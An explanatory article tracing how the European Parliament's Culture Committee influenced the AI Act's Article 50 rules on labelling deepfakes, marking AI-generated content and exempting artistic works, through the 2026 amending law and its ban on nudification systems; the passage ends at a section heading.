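# The European Parliament's Culture Committee and the AI Act's rules on deepfakes and AI-generated content

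## The Culture Committee's part in making the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 50 covers deepfakes and other AI-generated content. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, must embed a machine-readable mark in the synthetic audio, images, video and text that their systems produce. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must tell people when an image, recording or video is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer only has to disclose that such content exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. Deployers must also disclose when AI wrote a text meant to inform the public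 on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. All these notices must be clear and must reach people no later than when they first encounter the content.

The European Parliament does most of its work on bills in standing committees. Its Committee on Culture and Education, known as CULT, handles education, the arts and media policy. CULT asked for a formal role in the AI Act because rules about manipulated video affect film-makers, satirists and broadcasters, and because the bill also regulated AI in exams and admissions. In June 2022 it adopted an opinion, which is a set of amendments recommended to the committees in charge. The opinion proposed wider labelling, an exemption for artistic works and new disclosures about how news and culture are recommended. It is hard to establish how much of Article 50 comes from that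 opinion, partly because a different committee had the strongest formal claim on the article.

### The Commission's rule of 2021

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, presented the bill on 21 April 2021. The deepfake rule was in Article 52(3), and lawmakers renumbered Article 52 as Article 50 in the final text. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) shows the Commission's wording beside the committee's own.

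The Commission put the duty to disclose on the "user" of the AI system, the early drafts' word for the deployer. The bill defined a user as any person, company or public body using a system under its authority, except in personal, non-professional activity such as a teenager faking a clip for friends. Users had to disclose that content was artificially generated or manipulated if it "appreciably" resembled existing persons, objects, places, events or other entities and a person would wrongly take it for authentic or truthful. The rule covered images, audio and video, but not text. Article 52(3) did not specify how prominent the notice should be or when it should appear. Recital 70, part of the explanatory preamble, added only that users should label the output and disclose its artificial origin. Providers, the companies that built the systems, had no duty under Article 52(3). They were covered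 by Article 52(1), which concerned telling people that they were talking to a machine.

Two exceptions lifted the duty completely. One applied where the law authorised the use in order to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The other applied, subject to "appropriate safeguards for the rights and freedoms of third parties", where the use was necessary for exercising the rights to freedom of expression and freedom of the arts and sciences guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. This second exception did not name any kind of work. A director who wanted to leave the label off a film would have had to argue that omitting it was necessary for exercising one of these rights, which is harder than showing that the work is a film. CULT proposed to exempt evidently artistic works explicitly.

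### Which committee controlled which article

The Parliament assigns a bill to a lead committee, whose report becomes the basis of the Parliament's position. Other committees can send opinions. An ordinary opinion, under Rule 56 of the Parliament's rules of procedure, is advisory, and the lead committee can vote down all of its amendments. Rule 57 gives a committee some influence by making it an "associated" committee. The lead committee must accept an associated committee's amendments without a vote on matters within that committee's exclusive competence. On matters of shared competence, the lead committee can reject the amendments, but the associated committee can then put them directly to the full Parliament. Under Rule 58, two committees lead jointly.

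The AI Act set off a long dispute over these roles. The Parliament first referred the bill to the Internal Market Committee (IMCO) alone, and in October 2021 Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported that work had not begun because several committees objected. The European Parliament's *Πρακτικά* (2021), the Greek edition of IMCO's minutes for 1 December 2021, records that the Civil Liberties Committee (LIBE) wanted to lead jointly, the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI) and the Industry Committee (ITRE) each challenged IMCO for the lead, and CULT asked only for association under Rule 57. On 8 October the committee chairs' conference recommended that JURI share the lead with IMCO and that LIBE be an associated committee.

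The political group leaders decided otherwise on 1 December. According to the European Parliament's *Protokoll från sammanträdet den 25 januari 2022* (2022), the Swedish edition of IMCO's minutes, LIBE got the joint lead and JURI became an associated committee. JURI and ITRE both got exclusive and shared competences, while CULT got only shared competences, as the chairs had recommended in October.

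The minutes record kinds of power but not article numbers, which come from two outside sources. *Highlights from the Past Week*, a newsletter from the German internet industry association eco, listed the exclusive articles in March 2022. *Zuständige Parlamentsausschüsse* (2024), from the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the same division in the Act's final numbering and also identifies CULT's part, which the newsletter does not.

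| Committee | Role from 1 December 2021 | Articles, in the 2021 numbering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMCO and LIBE | Joint lead | The bill as a whole, apart from the exclusive articles below |
| JURI | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | Exclusive: 13 (information for users), 14 (human oversight), 52 (transparency), 69 (codes of conduct) |
| ITRE | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | Exclusive: 15 (accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity), 55 (small firms) |
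| CULT | Associated, shared competences only | A part in classifying high-risk systems (Article 6) |

The environment and transport committees gave ordinary opinions. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) counted seven committees involved in all and listed transparency requirements among JURI's exclusive powers.

So JURI had exclusive competence over Article 52. CULT could still propose amendments to the article, and proposed six, but these were only advisory, and the lead committees were supposed to take JURI's text. CULT's shared competence probably did not change this, since it could not cover a matter exclusive to JURI. CULT had a stronger claim over the list of high-risk systems, which have sensitive uses and must meet the Act's heavier requirements before anyone sells or uses them. None of these committee rights bound the Council, which represents the member states' governments and also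 had to agree to the whole text.

### How the opinion came about

CULT set out a position on AI in the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021), dated 19 April 2021, two days before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Sabine Verheyen, a member of the centre-right European People's Party who chaired CULT, drafted it as an own-initiative report, which states a position but has no legal force. The committee voted 25 in favour and none against, with four abstentions (European Parliament, 2021).

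Rather oddly, the report's recital AN describes deepfakes as growing exponentially and as "an imminent threat to democracy", but adds that most are easy to spot and that AI detection tools generally succeed in filtering them out. This was in early 2021, before the public had image generators that work from a typed sentence. The recital ends by noting that there is no legal framework on the issue. It mentions labelling only as something AI tools could do to combat fakes, which is at most a distant precursor of a disclosure duty on the people who make them. Other recitals warn that automated recommendations could narrow media pluralism, credit AI with useful innovation in newsrooms, such as automated weather and sports reports, and call for AI in education to count as high-risk. CULT returned to all of these subjects in 2022.

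Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate sitting with the Greens, was the rapporteur for the 2022 opinion, the member who drafts the committee's text. The opinion's procedural page dates his appointment to 13 July 2021, but Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021) reported in mid-December that CULT had "now" chosen its rapporteur. The official date is more reliable, and the news item probably appeared in December because the committees' roles were settled that month.

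Before the draft came out, Kolaja used *The AI Act from the CULT perspective* to ask for bans on dangerous practices with no exceptions for governments, outside assessment of high-risk systems instead of self-assessment by their makers, and free and open-source software. His example from education was e-proctoring, software that watches students during remote exams. He listed "transparency obligations" among the topics of his draft but did not elaborate on labelling or discuss deepfakes. The short justification at the front of the adopted opinion does not mention deepfakes either. It covers exams, machine-generated news, recommendation of audiovisual works, social scoring and biometric surveillance.

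CULT discussed Kolaja's draft on 15 March 2022. The same morning, JURI's agenda included its own draft opinion, by the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a notice on the CULT debate, lists 22 March as the deadline for amendments and mid-May as the expected time of the vote. CULT voted on 15 June. The European Parliament's *Πρακτικά* (2022), CULT's minutes in Greek, record 24 votes in favour, none against and no abstentions, with support from all seven political groups.

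The committee reached that unanimity after adopting only 55 of the 270 amendments members had tabled. It rejected 154, and the other 61 were withdrawn. Some of Kolaja's own aims were dropped too. In his justification, he announced a wider ban on social scoring and a ban on remote biometric identification in public places. Both would have required changes to Article 5, but none of the 71 amendments in the European Parliament's published opinion touches that article. Nor does any of them require outside assessment or open-source code. The amendments do include a proposal to add e-proctoring to the high-risk list. The opinion therefore seems to reflect what the whole committee could accept, and the justification seems a poor guide to its contents.

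Public reports of the vote barely covered the rules on AI-generated content. An announcement carried by IEU Monitoring (2022) began with transparency for machine-generated news and cultural recommendations, but most of its text and its only quotation were about education. Kolaja gave the example of a proctoring system that mistakes darker skin for a dark object in a student's hand and reports the student for cheating. Agence Europe's *Report on opinion of Marcel Kolaja on artificial intelligence adopted* (2022) followed the same order in a few lines, also quoted him on exams and, like the announcement, did not mention deepfakes.

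The opinion's annex names those from whom Kolaja received input:

- **Digital rights, consumer and disability groups:** Access Now, EDRi, Defenddigitalme, the consumer federation BEUC and the European Disability Forum.
- **Libraries and fact-checking:** the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions, the research libraries' association Liber Europe and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es.
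- **Companies:** Huawei, Meaning Processing, Saidot and the Czech testing company Scio.cz.
- **Academics:** Joanna Bryson (ethics and technology, Hertie School), Martin Senftleben (intellectual property law, University of Amsterdam) and Baptiste Caramiaux (a CNRS researcher at the Sorbonne).

The list includes no broadcaster, press publisher, film producer or artists' association, which is surprising for a text that proposed rules on news and an exemption for films. But rapporteurs draw up such lists voluntarily, so Kolaja may have heard from some of these groups without listing them.

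By the time CULT voted, the lead committees were already working on their own amendments. Parltrack, a site that collects parliamentary records, dates amendments from IMCO and LIBE members to 13 June 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* put the total under debate on 30 June at about 3,000. Kolaja was a full member of IMCO but only a substitute in CULT, so his ideas could have reached the lead committees without going through CULT's opinion.

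### The texts in order

These are the documents that matter for tracing the wording of Article 50.

- **21 April 2021:** the Commission's proposal, with Article 52(3).
- **15 June 2022:** CULT adopts its opinion, published the next day.
- **12 September 2022:** the date on the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022), Voss's text for JURI.
- **6 December 2022:** the Council's general approach, the governments' negotiating position.
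- **14 June 2023:** the Parliament's mandate, its own negotiating position, based on the lead committees' report of 22 May.
- **1 December 2023:** the Council's four-column table.
- **8 December 2023:** the deal between Parliament and Council, after a last round that Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* timed at more than 37 hours.
- **13 June 2024:** the date of the adopted Act, with Article 50.
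- **16 June 2026:** the Parliament's first-reading position on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law amending the Act, as reproduced by the Council of the EU (2026). CULT had scheduled a vote on an opinion on this law too, for 5 March, with Emma Rafowicz as rapporteur, according to the European Parliament's *Draft agenda* (2026).

Negotiators in a trilogue, the closed negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, work from a four-column table. It divides the bill into numbered rows, which they use to refer to provisions. In April 2026, for example, the Council of the EU (2026) discussed new prohibitions in the amending law as rows 64g to 64s. The first three columns give the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's mandate and the Council's mandate, and the fourth gives any compromise drafted so far. The table of 1 December 2023 therefore shows which wording each institution wanted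 a week before the deal, although the fourth column could still change in the last round. The table has no column for committees, so a phrase from CULT's opinion can appear only if it entered the Parliament's mandate, and it is then attributed to the Parliament.

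## What must be labelled, how visibly and from when

The Commission's 2021 deepfake rule required only disclosure. CULT wanted it to cover more kinds of content and to specify how and when people see the notice. Amendment 53 in the European Parliament's published opinion added "text" and "scripts" to the images, audio and video in Article 52(3), and required a disclosure that was "clear, repetitive, timely and visible". Amendment 56 set conditions for every notice under Article 52, including the one telling people that they are talking to a machine. People had to receive the notice no later than their first interaction or exposure, and it had to be accessible to children, people with disabilities and vulnerable groups. Where possible, it also had to come with "intervention or flagging procedures", which CULT did not define but which would presumably have included a button for reporting the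 content. Amendment 18 added the same ideas to recital 70, along with a disclaimer and formats suited to elderly people and migrants.

CULT gave no reasons for these amendments, but the Commission's recital 70 suggests an argument for them. It names impersonation and deception as the risks, whether or not the system is high-risk. If deception is the harm, a forged letter can do as much damage as a forged recording, and a notice in the closing credits comes too late. A "repetitive" notice makes sense for a livestream, where people who join late would miss a notice shown once, but less so for a photograph or a one-page letter. CULT did not specify how often a notice should recur.

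### Two definitions of a deepfake

The opinion gives two different definitions of "deep fake". Amendment 33, which adds the term to the bill's list of definitions, covers manipulated or synthetic content featuring "persons purported to be authentic and truthful". Amendment 53 keeps the Commission's broader wording, which also covers content resembling existing objects, places or events.

An AI-generated picture of a famous building on fire, with no people in it, is a deepfake under amendment 53 but not under amendment 33. A photorealistic portrait of someone who does not exist is arguably a deepfake only under amendment 33, which, unlike amendment 53, does not require a resemblance to something real. Amendment 33's definition also does not mention AI, so a photograph altered by hand would meet it, although the duty to disclose applied only to users of AI systems.

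CULT did not indicate which definition should prevail. Amendment 53 fully describes the content that needs a notice, so the duty would probably have followed that description, leaving amendment 33 with little effect.

The mismatch seems to come from combining texts by different people. Parltrack's *Activities of Dace MELBĀRDE related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes a definition tabled by Melbārde, a Latvian member of the European Conservatives and Reformists who negotiated the opinion for her group as a shadow rapporteur. Her definition covered "manipulated or synthetic audio or visual media" featuring supposedly authentic persons. Amendment 33 repeats it and adds audiovisual content, text and scripts. Amendment 53 is much closer in wording to a text that Social Democrats tabled in the Legal Affairs Committee (JURI).

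### The case for lighter duties

Melbārde also proposed amendment 238, the opinion's most direct challenge to labelling, which would have added one sentence to Article 52(3): "Users shall be able to opt out of such disclosure notifications." Read literally, this would have abolished the duty, because the bill's "users" were the ones who had to give the notice.

She more likely meant that viewers could switch the notices off. That idea is easier to defend, because people who see the same warning all day may stop reading it. It would still have been hard to apply outside large platforms, since a broadcaster or newspaper cannot show a notice to only some of its audience.

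Parltrack gives no justification for amendment 238, but Melbārde's other amendments show her concerns. She wanted a law that did not hamper innovation and uptake, support for small firms in the cultural sector, and regular Commission checks on small providers' compliance costs. CULT adopted some of her language on innovation and small firms but not the opt-out.

The governments also took a lighter approach, without any opt-out. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a correction to the four-column table of 1 December 2023, shows that their general approach kept the Commission's deepfake duty word for word. It did not extend to text, and it had no flagging procedures or list of vulnerable groups. The governments did add a separate paragraph requiring notices to be "clear and distinguishable" and to arrive by the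 first interaction or exposure, so they agreed with CULT on timing.

### Which words survived

JURI members had tabled much of CULT's wording before CULT voted. The European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), a set of proposals from individual JURI members dated 24 March 2022, contains close matches for CULT's amendments 53 and 56. The table compares the main elements. A "yes" under JURI means that at least one member proposed the element, not that the committee adopted it.

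| Element | CULT's opinion | JURI members, March 2022 | Parliament's mandate | Adopted Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Yes, with scripts | Yes, with scripts | Yes, without scripts | Separate, narrower duty |
| Objects, places and events | In 53, not in 33 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Repetitive" | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Timely" and "visible" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice by first exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
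| Access for people with disabilities and children | Yes | Yes | Yes | General accessibility requirements |
| Flagging procedures | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name of whoever made the content | No | Yes | Yes, whenever possible | No |

The only clearly original word in CULT's disclosure duty is "repetitive", and it did not even reach the Parliament's mandate.

The mandate covered text, but it limited deepfakes to depictions of people appearing to say or do things they had not, "without their consent". The picture of the burning building would have needed no label. Nor would an advertisement with a singer's cloned voice, if the singer had licensed the clone. Yet a label is there to protect the audience, which is deceived whether or not the person depicted has consented. The mandate also put a definition in Article 3 that opened with "manipulated or synthetic audio", as amendment 33 does. Melbārde's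 original opens the same way, so the phrase could have reached the lead committees without CULT's opinion.

By December 2023 the negotiators had returned to the Commission's three media (image, audio and video) and created a separate duty for text, limited to text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The adopted Article 3(60) also returns to the Commission's list of persons, objects, places, entities and events, but drops the word "appreciably", so the content only has to resemble them. The Act puts the definition in Article 3, as CULT proposed, without using CULT's description of a deepfake. It also covers text, as CULT wanted, but much more narrowly. In JURI, Social Democrats and the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski had also proposed adding text.

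Most of the Parliament's detail on the form of the notice also has a parallel in JURI. Ibán García Del Blanco and three other Social Democrats proposed naming whoever had generated the content. Brando Benifei proposed a clearly visible label to inform people that the content was inauthentic, and said he had taken the wording from the Parliament's position on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Both ideas appear in the mandate. Benifei was one of the two members leading work on the AI Act for the lead committees, so he had little need for CULT to pass the idea on.

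The negotiators then removed nearly all of this detail from the deepfake duty. The adopted Article 50(5) requires information to be "clear and distinguishable", the Council's phrase. The Czech member Jiří Pospíšil had proposed "clear and easily distinguishable" in JURI nine months before the governments adopted their general approach. It is hard to tell who borrowed from whom, because the governments had been working on their own drafts.

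The requirement to label content by the time of first exposure was the most successful element and is the hardest to attribute. It appears in CULT's amendment 56, two JURI amendments, both institutions' mandates and the adopted Act. One of the JURI amendments, number 759, is almost identical to CULT's whole paragraph, including the passages on accessibility and flagging. Parltrack dates the amendments that Melbārde tabled in CULT to 1 April 2022, a week after JURI's. García Del Blanco, the first signatory of number 759, was also a substitute in CULT and voted for its opinion in June. The Social Democrats may well have tabled the same paragraph in both committees. The dates do not prove that CULT copied JURI, because Kolaja's draft opinion had been circulating since at least mid-March.

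The adopted text keeps only a general reference to accessibility. It requires notices to meet "applicable accessibility requirements", which refers to standards in other laws, and no longer mentions children. The mandate included flagging procedures "where relevant and appropriate", which matches the wording of Pospíšil's amendment, while CULT had written "where possible". The draft agreement of December 2023 no longer included these procedures.

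### Where the marking duty came from

Article 50(2) of the adopted Act requires providers to mark synthetic content whether or not it could deceive anyone. A generated image of a dragon, for example, needs a mark even though it needs no deepfake label. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Tools are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the deployer's input.

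The providers' marking duty does not come from CULT's opinion. Amendment 53 concerns users, who are also responsible for the labelling in recital 70. CULT's only change to the providers' duty in Article 52(1) was to replace "intended to interact" with "used to interact". The JURI amendments to Article 52 contain no marking duty either.

The marking duty is also absent from both institutions' negotiating positions. The closest provision in the Parliament's mandate required developers of generative foundation models, the large models behind text and image generators, to follow Article 52(1), the rule that people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Negotiators therefore most likely added the marking duty during the trilogue in the second half of 2023.

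The Council of the European Union's correction covers only the rows on deepfakes and the paragraphs after them, which contain no duty to mark content. But the draft agreement in those rows would have let the Commission adopt implementing acts, which are detailed binding rules, on the "labelling and detection" of artificial content. The corrected version added a clause on codes of practice for the same purpose. Detection works much better if providers have marked the content, so the negotiators probably already had marking in mind. It is still unclear which institution proposed marking.

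### The 2026 dispute over the deadline

Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law amending the Act, the Commission wanted to give providers of generative systems already on the market by then until 2 February 2027 to comply with the marking duty. It argued that providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market.

CULT opposed any delay. Its opinion, drafted by the French Social Democrat Emma Rafowicz, would have deleted both the new deadline and the recital explaining it (amendments 27 and 10). The committee adopted the opinion on 5 March 2026 by 18 votes to none, with three abstentions from groups to the right of the European People's Party. CULT gave no specific reason for rejecting the delay on marking, but it also voted to delete the postponement of the rules for high-risk systems, so it seems to have objected to delaying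 the Act in general.

CULT had a weaker formal position than in 2022. The title page of Kolaja's opinion lists it as an associated committee, a status that brought procedural rights, but that of Rafowicz's opinion does not. Rafowicz also had little time, as the committee voted just over six weeks after she became rapporteur on 20 January.

The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, gave existing systems four extra months, until 2 December 2026. The Commission had proposed six months and CULT none. The law's text does not indicate who shortened the period, and CULT's opinion is weak evidence that CULT did, since it proposed no intermediate date. The law also postponed the high-risk rules, to December 2027 and August 2028.

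The extra time applied only to marking the output of older systems. Providers launching a system from 2 August 2026 had to mark its output immediately, and deployers had to disclose deepfakes from the same day. Until 2 December, a company could therefore be obliged to label a fake video made with an older system whose provider did not yet have to mark its output.

### Guidelines and the code of practice

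Article 50 leaves practical questions open, such as where a label goes on a video or which kind of mark is robust enough. A voluntary code of practice is meant to answer them, alongside Commission guidelines on the scope of the duties. The Commission published a first draft of the code in December 2025. The draft proposed that providers combine several marking techniques, including metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique is reliable enough. For deployers, it proposed a common icon to identify deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest.

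The amending law then changed the code's legal standing. Under the original Article 50(7), the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act. The Commission proposed replacing approval with an optional assessment of whether following the code was enough to comply with the marking duty. CULT's amendment 20 would have restored the power to approve codes. It would also have required codes to address how to inform people proportionately, even about lower-risk systems, particularly in education, media, culture and public services.

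CULT got neither change. It had also weakened its own case, because its amendment 13 kept the Commission's recital on why the power of approval should be removed. Article 50(7), as adopted in the European Union's amending law, does not mention the sectors CULT listed. According to the recitals, formal approval is unnecessary because the codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code therefore cannot use its signature to prove that it complies with Article 50.

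The adopted paragraph is nevertheless stricter than the Commission's proposal. The Commission must assess the code, whereas the proposal only allowed it to do so. The assessment covers deployers' disclosure duties as well as marking. If the Commission finds the code inadequate, it can impose common rules through an implementing act.

### The ban on "nudification" systems

Labels do little for a person whose face appears in a fake nude, because the image is humiliating even when viewers know it is fake. In 2023, negotiators drafted a recital stating that the labelling requirement should not influence decisions on whether content is illegal. In 2026, lawmakers went further and banned some of the systems that make such images.

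CULT asked, in amendments 7 and 17 of its opinion, for a ban on any system that "can" produce images or videos of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activities, and can facilitate sharing them without consent. It complained that the Commission had missed a deadline for reviewing the Act's list of prohibited practices, and that it was unclear whether the list already covered nudification apps. The proposed ban was very broad, since many general-purpose image generators could meet its description if someone found a way around their filters.

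The full Parliament also wanted a ban, but a narrower one than CULT's. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out its amendments of 26 March, which covered realistic depictions of identifiable people without their consent and exempted providers and deployers with effective safety measures. The adopted ban is closer to this version than to CULT's, so CULT can claim to have supported the ban early but not to have shaped its limits.

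Under the European Union's amending law, a provider breaks the ban by releasing a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it by releasing a system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical modification and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. The law also covers audio, and a separate prohibition applies to child sexual abuse material. CULT had mentioned both in its recital but not in its proposed article.

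The part of the ban that applies to providers probably matters most, because someone who fakes a nude of a classmate for private amusement is not a deployer under the Act, but the company offering the app is still a provider. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, when the extra time for marking ended.

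## Whether art and satire should be exempt

Under the Commission's proposal, film-makers who left the label off a deepfake would have had to show that this was necessary for free expression. Amendment 54 in CULT's opinion, published by the European Parliament, offered an easier test. It lifted the duty to label deepfakes in any "evidently artistic, creative or fictional cinematographic or analogous work", so a producer would only have had to show what kind of work it was. CULT also kept the free-expression exception, which could still cover uses that failed the new test.

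The amendment's wording is ambiguous. "Cinematographic" might qualify only "fictional", which would exempt any evidently creative work, or it might qualify the whole list, which would limit the exemption to films and similar works. The amendment does not mention satire, although a satirical sketch would probably count as creative. It also omits the Commission's exception for uses authorised by law to fight crime. Police officers who faked a voice to catch a fraudster would have had to disclose the fake, defeating its purpose. The omission may have been unintentional, since CULT gave no reason for it and kept similar exceptions for chatbots and biometric categorisation in amendments 51 and 52. The adopted Act kept the exception for deepfakes. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is the only case in which a deployer does not have to disclose a deepfake at all.

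Amendment 18, CULT's matching change to recital 70, puts the exemption in the wrong sentence. It exempts creative, artistic or fictional films from the notice that people are interacting with an AI system, which has little to do with films. The recital's sentence on labelling deepfakes has no exception for art. Amendment 54 would have prevailed, because a recital cannot override an article, but the recital would not have helped anyone interpret the exemption.

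### The case for a full exemption

Disclosure is meant to prevent deception. When a drama shows a dead president giving a speech that never took place, viewers already know they are watching fiction, so a label protects nobody and can spoil the scene. The law firm Wiggin makes this argument for the entertainment industry, where simulating reality is central to the work and a rule aimed at deception is poorly suited.

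The rule also treats similar performances differently. An impressionist in heavy make-up can play a minister without a notice, but a broadcaster that produces the same impression with AI needs one. It would also be awkward for politicians to decide how comedians must present jokes about politicians.

The governments accepted much of this reasoning. Their general approach of December 2022 lifted the duty for any "evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional work or programme", subject to safeguards for third parties. The exemption mattered more in their version than it would in the adopted Act, where private users have no such duty. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) would have left people using AI for non-professional purposes outside the law except for its transparency obligations, so without the exemption, someone making parodies at home would have had to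 label them.

### The objection from authors and performers

Six European federations of composers, writers, screen directors, actors, musicians and screenwriters opposed the governments' exemption, though it might have been expected to please them. In FERA's *Joint statement from authors’ and performers’ organisations on Artificial Intelligence*, they called the wording "ambiguous and pernicious". They saw no compelling need for secrecy about AI in creative works and wanted maximum transparency in how producers develop, make and deliver them. They did not mention CULT's amendment 54, but their objection to the Council's text applies equally to it.

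The federations were mainly defending the people who make culture. If a producer can use a synthetic voice without telling anyone, the actor whose voice it resembles may never find out and therefore can't claim payment or credit. The statement refers to authors' and performers' economic rights and their moral rights, including the right to attribution.

This is a good argument for some form of disclosure, but a deepfake label is poorly suited to this purpose. A notice that a film contains generated images does not identify the performers whose work went into the system. The labelling duty also applies only to content that resembles something real and could pass as authentic, so it would not cover many uses of AI that worry composers and screenwriters.

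The federations also asked for the Legal Affairs Committee's (JURI's) amendments to be clarified so that the rule covered all deepfakes and so that creative works using AI required the consent of the person resembled or "otherwise concerned". Requiring consent makes sense for an actor whose voice a studio wants to clone, but it would also let a minister block political satire by refusing. The federations may have seen this problem, since their request mentions creative, artistic and fictional works but not satirical ones, though their statement does not discuss it.

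A broader coalition that included translators, visual artists and journalists took up the demand for transparency before the final round of negotiations. In CIAM's *Europe’s creative community urges EU policymakers to put transparency back*, the coalition asked for maximum transparency about training data as well as generated content.

Consent has since been dealt with largely in other areas of law. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* summarises a resolution asking the Commission to investigate protection against deepfakes that imitate people without their consent, including imitations of artists' performances. The resolution also calls for clear labels on purely AI-generated content. The performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS welcomed both points and argued that a lack of labelling standards should not delay the duty to disclose. Zolynski's *Deepfakes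 and Transparency Obligations* (2026) cites a study of what deepfakes mean for the cultural sectors, launched by the French government's advisory council on literary and artistic property.

### Limited disclosure

JURI proposed a compromise that required disclosure but relaxed its form. Its amendment 91, in the opinion that the European Parliament published in September 2022, covers evidently creative, satirical, artistic or fictional films, video games and similar works. Their makers would have to disclose that generated or manipulated content exists, in a clear and visible way "that does not hamper the display of the work". They would also have to disclose the applicable copyrights where relevant. Parliament adopted this wording almost unchanged in its mandate.

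Limited disclosure tells viewers about the AI and leaves the artist's scene intact. It also makes mistakes in borderline cases less serious. Under a full exemption, a wrong decision about whether a work is evidently artistic matters a great deal, because the work gets either an ordinary label or nothing. JURI's rule gives the audience some notice either way.

The negotiators softened the duty a little further. Their draft agreement, as corrected by the Council of the European Union on 1 December 2023, drops the words "clear and visible" and the requirement to disclose copyrights. It protects the "enjoyment" of the work as well as its display. Article 50(4) keeps these changes, but the notice must still appear by the first exposure. This need not ruin a thriller whose plot depends on a fake video, because an opening notice that the film contains AI-generated content does not have to identify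 the scene.

*AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* (Radel-Cormann, 2024) calls this treatment of artistic works an exemption, which could mislead a producer who reads it quickly. *May contain trace amounts of AI* (2026), a guide from the Polish law firm Wardyński & Partners, states more precisely that the clause softens the labelling obligation without entirely excluding it.

### One sketch under five texts

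A television satire could portray a real minister with a synthetic face and voice, without the minister's consent, so realistically that someone switching on halfway through could take it for an interview. The sketch counts as a deepfake under every version of the rule, but the broadcaster's duties differ between versions.

| Text | Exception or lighter duty | What the broadcaster owes viewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
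| Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Free expression, if leaving off the label is necessary | An ordinary disclosure, unless it can show necessity |
| CULT's opinion, June 2022 | Evidently creative work, or free expression | Nothing |
| Council's general approach, December 2022 | Evidently satirical work | Nothing |
| Parliament's mandate, June 2023 | Limited disclosure for satirical works, and a separate free-expression exception | A clear and visible notice that does not hamper the display |
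| Adopted Article 50(4), 2024 | Limited disclosure for satirical works | A notice that generated content exists, in a form that does not hamper display or enjoyment |

The result under the Parliament's mandate is less certain than the table suggests. The mandate kept the Commission's full exception for uses necessary for free expression, then added a sentence requiring limited disclosure for satire. Political satire is clearly free expression, so the broadcaster could have claimed the full exception. But a court would more likely have applied the specific rule on satire, because that rule would otherwise have had little effect.

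Under the mandate, content counted as a deepfake only if the person depicted had not consented, a condition that came from JURI's amendment 90. A studio that digitally made a willing star look younger would therefore not have had to tell viewers, while a satirist, who could hardly expect a minister to consent, would have. The adopted definition does not depend on consent, so both now need at least limited disclosure if the result could pass as authentic.

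CULT's category of evidently artistic works therefore survived, but its full exemption did not.

### Where "evidently artistic" came from

Within CULT, the most likely source of the exemption is Dace Melbārde, the Latvian conservative who also wanted to let users opt out of disclosure. Parltrack lists two almost identical amendments under her name, 240 and 241, dated 1 April 2022. Both exempt content that forms part of an "evidently artistic, creative or fictional cinematographic and analogous work". Both also keep the exception for fighting crime, so either someone else in CULT must have removed it or the committee lost it while combining texts.

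The lead committees' draft report, which the European Parliament (2022) dates to 20 April, did not amend Article 52 and contained no exemption for art. Amendment 297 would have classified as high-risk any system intended to make convincing fake audio or video of real people that significantly distorts what happened. The provider of the satirist's software might then have had to meet the Act's heavier requirements before selling it. The amendment also covered systems that write novels and scripts that could pass as human work. The two rapporteurs cited the potential for deception, and added that high-risk systems were not undesirable. They described the draft as containing points on which they could easily agree, so the missing exemption does not show that they opposed one.

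JURI's amendment 91, dated 12 September, seems to combine Melbārde's version of the phrase with the Council's. Like Melbārde's amendments, it applies where "the content" forms part of a work, whereas CULT's adopted text refers to "the use". It also refers to cinematographic and analogous works, as hers do. Its list of adjectives, "creative, satirical, artistic or fictional", and its words "work or programme" match the Council's wording exactly.

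Of these texts, JURI's opinion is the earliest to mention satire. *Industry Impacts*, a commentary by the Irish law firm William Fry, quotes a draft that the Czech presidency published on 19 October 2022, so the Council's version was public by then. The governments did not necessarily borrow from JURI, because successive Council presidencies had been revising the bill since 2021 and JURI could have taken the wording from one of their earlier drafts. The origin of "evidently artistic" is therefore uncertain, and Melbārde may not have been the first to use it.

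The adopted Act refers to an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work or programme". "Analogous" was in CULT's text and the Parliament's mandate but not in the Council's general approach. The Act also puts "artistic" before "creative", as CULT did, although word order is weak evidence of influence. CULT can reasonably claim to have backed the category before JURI and the Council adopted their positions, but the evidence is not enough to show that CULT invented it.

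### What happened to free expression

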